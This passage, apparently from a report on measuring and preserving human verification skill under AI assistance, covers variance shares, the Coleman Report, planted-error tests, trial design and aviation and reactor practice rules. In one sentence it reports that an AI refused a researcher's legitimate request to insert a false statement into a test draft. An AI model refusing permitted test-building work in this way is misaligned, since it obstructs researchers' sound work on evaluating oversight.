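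Seven of the 27 captains failed to stay within the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains were almost four times as likely to fail, yet the difference between the groups explains only about 7% of the variance in passing and failing. That figure is probably higher than it would be among airline pilots in general, because the researchers chose two extreme groups.

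The captains were also 20 years older, flew a much heavier aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions more on decision-making than on flying by hand. The larger study partly addresses this by comparing captains with captains and first officers with first officers, but long-haul pilots still fly different aircraft on different schedules. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) concludes that neither the aviation evidence nor the colonoscopy evidence isolates how automation weakens unaided performance.

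The pilot studies suggest a better version of the metric. A monitoring body could record how many reports each auditor has checked without AI in the past month, much as aviation rules count recent landings, instead of recording whether the auditor has AI. This measure would still vary when all auditors have AI, because some will practise more than others.

### Signs of uneven harm

The captains also varied much more in accuracy than the first officers. Perhaps some captains had kept their skill with little practice while others had lost it. A difference in raw variance, the variance of the scores before it is divided into shares, can be a sign of such uneven harm.

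Suppose skill has a variance of 1, and AI lowers the skill of half its users by 1 SD and leaves the other half unharmed. The average loss is 0.5 SD. If the loss is unrelated to users' initial skill, the variance among users rises by ½ × ½ × 1² = 0.25, to 1.25. If everyone lost 0.5 SD instead, the average loss would be the same but the variance would stay at 1.

The explained share barely differs between these two cases. When half the workforce has AI, access explains 5.9% of the variance if the loss is even and 5.3% if it is uneven.

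Uneven harm does not always increase the variance. In general,

variance after = variance before + variance of the losses − 2 × covariance of the losses with earlier skill

The covariance between skill and loss is positive when better users lose more. If only the weaker half of users lose 1 SD, the variance among users roughly doubles, to 2.05. If only the stronger half lose 1 SD, the variance falls to 0.45, because the best users drop towards the rest. The average loss is 0.5 SD in both cases.

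*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) illustrates such a fall with a randomized trial of online therapy for depression. After four months, the average depression score was 14.5 among patients who had received the therapy and 22.0 among those still waiting for it. The variance was about 31% lower in the therapy group, which fits the trial's finding that therapy helped severely depressed patients most. Adjusting for patients' initial scores shrank the difference in variance by about two-thirds. The evidence from this trial alone was weak, but when the researchers pooled 11 trials of computer-based therapy, the variance was about 18% lower with treatment.

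A change in variance can also come from the limits of the test. Ruscio and Roche (2012) note that an effective treatment may push many people to the top or bottom of a scale, which reduces the variance. The reverse could happen with auditors. If most of them find 19 or 20 of 20 planted errors, the test can't distinguish good auditors from excellent ones. Even if they all then lost the same amount of skill, their scores would move away from the ceiling and spread out.

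An unchanged variance also doesn't prove that everyone lost the same amount. Three auditors who used to find 10, 12 and 14 errors might now find 10, 8 and 12, respectively. The variance is the same, but the first auditor has lost nothing and the second finds 4 fewer errors.

Finding such differences takes a lot of people. A trial would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the average loss of 0.5 SD, but about 630 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise in variance from 1 to 1.25. A large monitoring body could run a trial of that size and then look for what the harmed users have in common.

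### The Coleman Report

Shares of variance were central to an American debate about schools in the 1960s. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 called for a survey of educational opportunity, and the sociologist James Coleman and six colleagues collected data on some 600,000 pupils. Their report, *Equality of Educational Opportunity* (1966), found that only about 10% to 20% of the variance in achievement among Black and white pupils lay between schools. Most people had expected the survey to show that poor and minority children did badly because their schools lacked resources.

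Gamoran and Long (2006), in a retrospective also titled *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, report that school facilities, curriculum, teachers and fellow pupils together explained 8% of the variance in ninth-graders' verbal scores. Adding family background and the pupils' own attitudes raised this to 38%. Many people concluded, in the words of one contemporary, that "Schools make no difference; families make the difference."

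#### Which factor goes first

Coleman's team first attributed to family background all the variance in scores that it could explain, because it is "prior to school influence", and credited schools only with what was left. Eric Hanushek describes the problem with this method in *What Matters for Student Achievement* (Education Next, 2016). If children of well-educated parents go to schools with experienced teachers, some of the variance in scores is associated with both factors. An analyst who accounts for parents' education first attributes all of that shared variance to the parents.

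*Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report* (Cain and Watts, 1968) calculates how much this can matter. In its example, each extra unit of school quality always raises results by 1, and each extra unit of family and neighbourhood background always raises them by 2. Cain and Watts then suppose that a government can move the good schools to rich or poor communities.

| Correlation between school quality and background | Explained by school quality if it goes first | Explained by school quality if background goes first |
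|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% |
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 19% |

The order in which schools and background enter the analysis doesn't matter if the two are unrelated. But when the best schools serve the best-off communities, the share of variance attributed to schools can be almost anything, even though the benefit of a better school stays the same.

A monitoring body would have to make the same choice. Suppose an extra SD of experience raises auditors' skill by 0.3 SD, an extra SD of AI use lowers it by 0.3 SD, and experienced auditors use AI less, with a correlation of −0.5. AI use then explains 20% of the variance in skill if it enters the regression first and 7% if experience does, and neither figure is the true importance of AI.

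A variance share also depends on how well each factor is recorded. In Education Next's *The Immensity of The Coleman Data Project* (2016), Caroline Hoxby points out that parents can observe teachers and get their children into good teachers' classes. The Coleman survey recorded only crude facts about teachers, such as years of experience, so family background may have been a better guide to teaching quality than the school data were. A regression would then attribute good teachers' effects to family background. Similarly, if a firm has detailed personnel files but records AI use only as yes or no, some of AI's effect may appear to come from age or job title.

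#### Did the conclusion survive?

Hoxby accepts the report's analysis of variance but considers its conclusions about causes unwarranted, even those that are right. Some of those conclusions have held up well. Gamoran and Long report that school resources still had little effect when other researchers changed the order of the factors or looked at regression slopes instead of variance shares. Morgan and Jung (2016), in *Still No Effect of Resources, Even in the New Gilded Age?*, found only very weak links between spending and test scores in the high school class of 2004.

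But extra school spending can be worth the money even when the link between spending and results across schools is weak. *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?* (Jackson and Mackevicius, 2024) pooled studies of policies that changed school spending. On average, an extra $1,000 per pupil for four years raised test scores by 0.032 SD and the proportion of pupils going to college by 2.8 percentage points. If half of all pupils got the extra money, it would explain about 0.025% of the variance in test scores. *A State-Level Perspective on School Spending and Educational Outcomes* (Reber and Goodman, 2025) uses this causal estimate as a benchmark because the link between spending and results across American states is also weak.

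Schooling can also matter a great deal when differences between schools explain little, as the Spanish school reform showed. In Atlanta, the test scores of advantaged and disadvantaged children diverged more during the summer holidays than during the school year, which suggests that going to school limited the gap. A comparison of pupils at different schools could not have revealed this, because almost every child attends school.

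#### Effects and costs

Cain and Watts wanted policymakers to ask what a change would achieve for its cost. In their example, school quality and background are unrelated, and background explains four times as much variance as school quality. But if improving background by one unit costs $25 billion and improving schools by one unit costs $5 billion, a dollar spent on schools does 2.5 times as much good as a dollar spent on background. They make a similar point about body weight, where height explains more of the differences between people than sugar does, but people can't lose weight by changing their height. Likewise, experience may explain more of the differences between auditors than AI does, but a firm can change its AI rules quickly, while experience takes years to gain.

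Cain and Watts also warned that judging policies by explained variance risks "declaring a policy feeble simply because historically it was not vigorously applied." Coleman had worried, in reply to earlier critics, that publishing the regression slopes would lead to reckless interpretations. Cain and Watts answered that it was hardly more responsible to publish numbers that look more reasonable only because they always lie between 0 and 1. I think they were right, and a regulator might favor the unexplained share for the same bad reason.

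The 1966 report contains a good example of how to compare variance shares. Spending per pupil explained 3.0% of the variance in scores among Black twelfth-graders in the South and 0.09% among those in the North. Coleman and colleagues checked whether this was because spending varied more in the South. Its variance there was at most a third as large, so the shares understated how much stronger the relationship between spending and scores was in the South. If scores were about equally spread out in both regions, the slope was at least ten times as steep in the South. The researchers did not conclude that money had caused the difference, because spending was correlated with other features of a community and its contribution nearly vanished once they took account of a pupil's schoolmates.

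### Reading the average, variance and share together

A monitoring body that insists on publishing the share should at least publish the average score and the raw variance with it. Together, the three figures rule out some explanations, though most patterns still fit more than one. The table is for an unaided test and assumes that AI users start out somewhat behind other people, except where noted.

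| Average score | Raw variance | Explained share | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | No change | No change | Everyone has lost the same amount of skill, the test has become harder for everyone, or everyone is trying less hard. |
| Falls | Rises | Rises | AI users have lost more skill, or AI has spread to as much as half the workforce with the same loss per user. |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | AI has spread well beyond half the workforce with the same loss per user, or people without AI are losing skill too. |
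| Falls | Falls | Rises | The most skilled AI users have lost the most. |
| Falls | Rises | Falls | AI has reached nearly everyone and harms some people much more than others. |
| No change | No change | Rises | Managers have moved AI from stronger to weaker staff, and nobody's skill has changed. |
| No change | Rises | Falls | The test has become less reliable, or new recruits come from more varied backgrounds. |
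| No change | Falls | Rises | The test has become more reliable, or training has made people more alike. |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | AI users who were already level with the others, or ahead of them, have learned from AI. |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | AI users have regained lost skill, or people are secretly using AI during the test. |

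## Tests that detect a loss directly

A fall in auditors' scores can mean that they have lost skill, are trying less hard, or have become more reluctant to call something an error. To find out which, a monitoring body can randomly assign some auditors to practise with AI, then test all of them without it on cases where the right answers are known.

### A test with planted errors

Suppose an auditor checks 100 account entries under supervision and without AI. The testers have verified all the entries and then planted errors in 20. A hit is a planted error she marks as wrong, and a false alarm is a correct entry she marks as wrong. She makes 16 hits out of a possible 20 (80%) and 8 false alarms out of a possible 80 (10%). Two years later, after using AI at work, she takes an equally hard test and makes 14 hits (70%) and 4 false alarms (5%).

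If the testers count only the errors she found, she has become worse. But she has also halved her false alarms. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell right entries from wrong ones from how readily she marks an entry as wrong. It assumes that each entry strikes her as more or less suspicious. The suspiciousness of correct entries follows a bell curve, that of wrong entries follows a second bell curve with the same spread and a higher average, and she marks everything above some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in SDs, is her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

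d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. On the first test, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. On the second, it is 0.52 − (−1.64), about 2.17. She tells right entries from wrong ones as well as before, but has become more cautious about marking them. If her hits had fallen to 70% while her false alarms stayed at 10%, d′ would have dropped to 1.81, which would suggest a real loss.

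Her caution still matters to her employer, because she now misses six errors instead of four. Her employer can fix this by telling her to mark more entries, without retraining her. With her present d′, she could get back to 80% hits with a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

How cautious she should be depends on how common errors are and what mistakes cost. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule. If only the costs of mistakes count, she should mark an entry when her impression of it is at least this many times as likely for a wrong entry as for a correct one:

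(correct entries ÷ wrong entries) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold on this test is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. With a d′ of 2.12, that threshold gives 93% hits and 26% false alarms, so she was too cautious about marking errors even the first time. In real accounts, where perhaps one entry in a thousand is wrong, the best threshold is about 100, and she should mark only the most obvious 13% of errors. The hit rate on a test with many errors is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate at work. Comparing d′ is safer because it does not depend on the threshold, as long as the two bell curves are a fair description.

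One such test is too short to judge one person. With 20 errors and 80 correct entries, the margin of error for an auditor's d′ is about 0.7 either way, so only a very large loss would stand out. Averages over many auditors are far more precise. When someone finds every error, d′ can't be calculated directly because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds half a hit and one error to the counts, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

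### Which errors to plant

A planted-error test measures how well people find the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) used such a test on several AI reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best reviewer found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Human overseers also struggle with omissions, so a test without any would overstate how well they find errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every sentence as an error could have scored highest. It is also unknown whether the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

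When Peh and colleagues built tests in which people check an AI's draft, they asked the AI to include a false statement. It refused, sometimes with an explanation that revealed the attempt to plant an error. They now use code to insert errors after the AI has replied, choosing types common in machine-written summaries, such as claims that the source doesn't support. They also include surprising but true statements, so that a person who is suspicious of everything loses marks.

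In simulations, an AI given both the draft and the source corrected every planted error in all 15 runs, so a test of this kind needs supervision if people are meant to take it without AI.

### Random practice, two tests and a retest

Signal detection can show that ability has fallen, but it can't show why. For that, the body needs a lottery. Everyone first takes an unaided test. Half of the auditors then work with AI for six months, while the other half do the same kind of work without it. Next, each auditor checks some sets of entries with AI and some without. Finally, both groups do a month of checking without AI and take another unaided test. The results might look like this:

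| Average d′ | Start, without AI | After six months, without AI | After six months, with AI | After renewed practice, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Worked with AI | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

After six months, the two groups' unaided scores differ by 0.4. Because a lottery assigned people to the groups, the gap is the effect of having worked with AI rather than without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a similar design for people who check factual claims and calls this gap the Epistemic Transfer Effect.

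The gap alone doesn't prove that anyone lost skill. It would also be 0.4 if the auditors with AI had stayed at 2.1 while the others improved to 2.5, but then AI would only have held back learning. The starting test shows that the auditors with AI did lose skill, falling from 2.1 to 1.8. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* gives a possible real example of slower learning. The study randomly varied what it cost people to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. Everyone's rate of earning rewards improved, by 1.95 among people without AI and by 1.32 among those who could get help at low cost, though the evidence for a difference was weak.

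Comparing a later test with the starting test is fair only if the two are equally hard. Checking for measurement invariance helps, as does giving auditors the same sets of entries in different orders, so that no set is used only at the start or only at the end.

Comparing each group's scores with and without AI shows how much AI helps during the test. AI adds 0.5 to the scores of auditors who had worked without it and 1.0 to the scores of those who had worked with it. Trattner calls this difference the Tool-Removal Cost, but warns that it does not measure lost skill. In the table, it is larger for the auditors who had worked with AI mainly because they score lower without it, and partly because they score slightly higher with it.

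The last column shows whether the loss was rust or internalized deskilling. After a month of renewed practice, the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1, so most of the loss was rust. If the second group had remained at 1.8, the loss would be internalized. Both groups must do the same renewed practice, or the retest would confuse recovery with ordinary learning. The body should decide in advance how much practice is a fair chance to recover.

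Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the easiest of their three training problems to treat in principle, since the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are much more pessimistic about deep losses. In their mathematical model, people need some remaining skill to relearn, so below a certain level they barely recover even when the AI is gone. Their calibration is rough; for example, they treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of ability. Simpler models of forgetting predict recovery, so a retest could help decide between those models and theirs.

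#### Effort, timing and the test itself

A lottery makes the groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop one group from trying less hard later. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up more often after losing an AI assistant. To test for this, the body could offer a bonus for correct answers to a randomly chosen half of each group. If the bonus closes the gap between the groups, the auditors still have the skill but had stopped using it.

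The timing of a test also affects what it can show. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people answered questions without AI straight after a task. Those who had used AI did no worse, and some did slightly better. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, and the researchers say this can't show lasting skill. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days and testing people on new material, then adding later tests when people will use the tool for years.

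An unaided test also gives auditors some unaided practice, which those who work with AI need most. Trattner's solution is to give the first round of tests, with and without AI, to only a random half of each group. The others take only the delayed test, so their results show the effect of six months' work without the influence of earlier testing.

The body should look for gains as well as losses. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, a study of surgical training, trainees who had practised stitching with AI guidance did better than the others even when the guidance was off.

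### How many people and how many sites

For a gap between two groups of equal size, the number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ gap²

with the gap in SDs of the test scores. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 0.3 SD, n is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175. If a fifth of the auditors are likely to drop out, the trial should start with about 220 in each group. The starting test brings the number down again. If it correlates at 0.7 with the later one, adjusting for it removes about half of the variance, and 90 people per group who finish are enough.

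The retest needs a larger sample because it measures whether the gap has shrunk. With the same correlation between tests, the trial would need about 420 people per group to detect a fall in the gap from 0.3 SD to 0.15 SD.

Trattner declines to recommend a standard sample size, partly because the number of test items matters as well as the number of people. If 350 auditors all look for the same 20 errors, the result may hold only for those errors.

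A trial that finds no significant gap has not shown that AI is harmless. The body should set in advance the largest gap it would consider unimportant, then check whether the trial's margin of error rules out anything larger. If that limit is 0.3 SD in either direction, a trial with 175 people per group has about a three in four chance of passing the check when there is no true effect.

These numbers assume a lottery among individuals. If the body holds it among whole sites, to keep people without AI from borrowing their colleagues' access or picking up their habits, it needs more people, because colleagues resemble one another and each additional person at a site adds less information. The required number of people grows by a factor of

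1 + (people per site − 1) × share of variance between sites

A variance share is useful for working out how many people a trial needs. If 5% of the variance lies between sites and each site has 20 auditors, the required sample is multiplied by 1.95, from 175 people per group to about 340, or 18 sites per group. With 100 auditors at each site, it is multiplied by almost 6, to more than 1,000 people per group. Recruiting more sites therefore helps much more than testing more people at the same ones.

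Gan and Gan suggest introducing the AI to teams in stages, which employers may find easier to accept because every team eventually gets it. A lottery decides the order, and neighbouring teams start together. Researchers could hold a second lottery for extra training, to see whether the training prevents a decline.

### How much skill should an organisation keep?

A trial can measure a loss, but an employer also has to know whether the remaining skill is enough. Gan and Gan offer a way to work this out. They define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker.

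In their model, evidence about an error comes from three sources: what anyone could see without special training, what human skill adds, and what the checker adds. The sources are independent, and their contributions add up in units of d′ squared:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

Skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it, and both cost money. The organisation bears all the harm from missed errors and weighs it against these costs when choosing how much to spend. It knows that skill fades, so the outcome does not result from neglect.

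Gan and Gan solve the model for three checkers of different quality, allowing false alarms on 5% of correct cases. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
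| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The third organisation has the best checker, but its staff detect the fewest errors when the checker fails. They detect 21.5%, not much better than the 12.6% that people without any special training would detect. They have kept little skill because skill adds little while such a good checker works. If they had kept as much as the first organisation's staff, the third organisation would detect about 99.9% of errors with the checker working instead of 99.3%, a gain too small to justify the practice.

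These results come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and nobody has observed an organisation going from 75.0% to 21.5%. The third organisation's approach is also defensible, because failures are rare enough that it misses only 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the first. It does worse than the first only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the first misses 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error during a failure would cause. If a regulator required the third organisation to be able to detect at least half of errors at all times, its costs would rise by about 15%.

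The main result also holds only if human skill and the checker are substitutes. If interpreting the checker's warnings takes expertise, a better checker could make that expertise more valuable, and the organisation would have reason to keep more of it.

#### The measurement protocol

The protocol may be more useful than the simulated figures, because an organisation can replace the assumptions with its own measurements. The organisation first specifies a type of error and the share of such errors that people must catch when the checker fails. To catch 90% with 5% false alarms, people need a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.93. Squaring this gives 8.56, and subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves a required skill of 8.31, compared with 2.46 in the intermediate organisation.

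The organisation then tests the staff without the checker, the staff with it, and the checker alone, all on new cases with known answers. If the staff and the checker each have a d′ of 2, together they should reach the square root of 4 + 4, about 2.8. If they reach only 2.2, they may be picking up the same clues, or the staff may be deferring to the checker instead of using their own judgment. Repeating the checker's test on current work can also show whether it has become worse.

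Repeated unaided tests, together with records of practice and training, show how fast skill fades. Even with 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of one person's d′ is about 0.25, so the loss in a single period would be too small to detect. Gan and Gan recommend longer intervals, more cases or pooling the results of many people.

Finally, the organisation needs to know how long new training takes to work. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill, loses 10% each period, and can't benefit from new training until four periods after a failure begins. Existing staff have to cover the first four periods, so it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37 units. Retraining people after the checker fails doesn't help during those periods, but the organisation can accept more false alarms in the meantime. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the third organisation's detection rate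 at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

### Practice rules for reactors and airliners

Some industries already require people to practise skills they rarely need. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses* rules require the operator of a nuclear power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before working independently again. Every operator must also pass an operating test each year and regularly practise for emergencies. Operators must practise for some of these, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, every year, and can do so on a simulator.

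The *Pilot qualification* section of the Code of Federal Regulations sets a less demanding rule for airline pilots. A pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and those made in a good enough simulator count. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three more takeoffs and landings while a check pilot watches, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The section does not specify how much of this flying the pilot must do by hand.

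A minimum amount of practice doesn't guarantee skill. The long-haul captains in the 2014 simulator study landed about three times as often as the American rule requires, yet about a quarter of them flew outside the limits for a pilot's licence.

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no way of finding out whether airlines were doing so. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

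Tests did not fill the gap, because they allowed automation. One pilot who conducted official evaluations told the auditors that most candidates switch on the autopilot as soon as they can. Asking pilots how often they fly by hand is no substitute either. In a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet their average scores for basic manoeuvres without automation ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the FAA's standard of 4.

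The FAA replied that it had always required manual skills and that a new training rule would add more exercises in them. The Office of Inspector General left its recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra exercises would be enough. A body that oversees AI users could make the same mistake by recommending unaided practice without recording it. Gan and Gan propose copying the reactor rules instead, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the number of errors people need to catch, not on hours.

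### Costs and objections

#### Withholding AI that works

If AI improves detection, a trial that withholds it can do harm. Suppose auditors find 90% of errors with AI and 80% without. For every 1,000 real errors that reach the group without AI, 100 more get through than would with it. The firm can avoid most of this harm by having that group finish its own check and then running the AI before the report goes out. This mainly adds time. But these auditors will see what the AI found and may learn from it, so the trial then compares two ways of using AI rather than AI with no AI, which may be the more practical comparison.

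The tests take less time than regular practice without AI. Three two-hour tests for 350 auditors take 2,100 hours, a little more than one person's working year, while the practice has to continue indefinitely. In Park and colleagues' model, people who do 20% of tasks without AI keep most of their ability, but no trial has established that figure.

#### Artificial tests

People who know they are looking for planted errors probably look harder than they do in ordinary work. They may also learn which kinds of errors testers tend to plant. The aviation auditors cite a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both in the predictable form common in training and unexpectedly. The study found that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights.

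An employer could plant errors in ordinary work without telling staff, which would measure attention as well as ability. It would then have to remove every planted error before the work reached a client, and staff might reasonably resent the secrecy. The announced test is still useful because it shows what people can do when they try. If they can't find the errors even then, being more vigilant at work won't help.

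#### Skills that people no longer need

The strongest reason not to worry about losing a skill is that it may no longer be useful. Few people regret that they can't do long division quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that people with AI are often more capable than they were before, even if they have become less capable without it. In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) find that people should use AI whenever they can for some tasks, but should not use it for others even when it is available. Which approach is better depends on how often the task comes up, how fast the skill fades and how often AI is available.

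Many skills don't need to be preserved, and a body that tried to preserve them all would waste a great deal of people's time. But a task may be worth handing over even when the practice it provides is worth keeping. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) draws this distinction. An auditor may never again need to write routine reports, but writing them may be how she learned what a report should contain. Simulations could replace that practice, and a trial could test whether they do.

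Not every failure calls for human skill. Gan and Gan accept that the necessary reserve can be zero if an organisation can postpone the decision, suspend the service or rely on a second checker. A second AI is a serious alternative, but it helps only where it catches errors that the first one misses. When Litvak pooled the findings of all the AI reviewers, they caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone. The seven they all missed were omissions. An employer can therefore let people forget how to add up a column of figures, which a spreadsheet does reliably and another can confirm. It has much more reason to keep testing whether they would notice a debt missing from the accounts.
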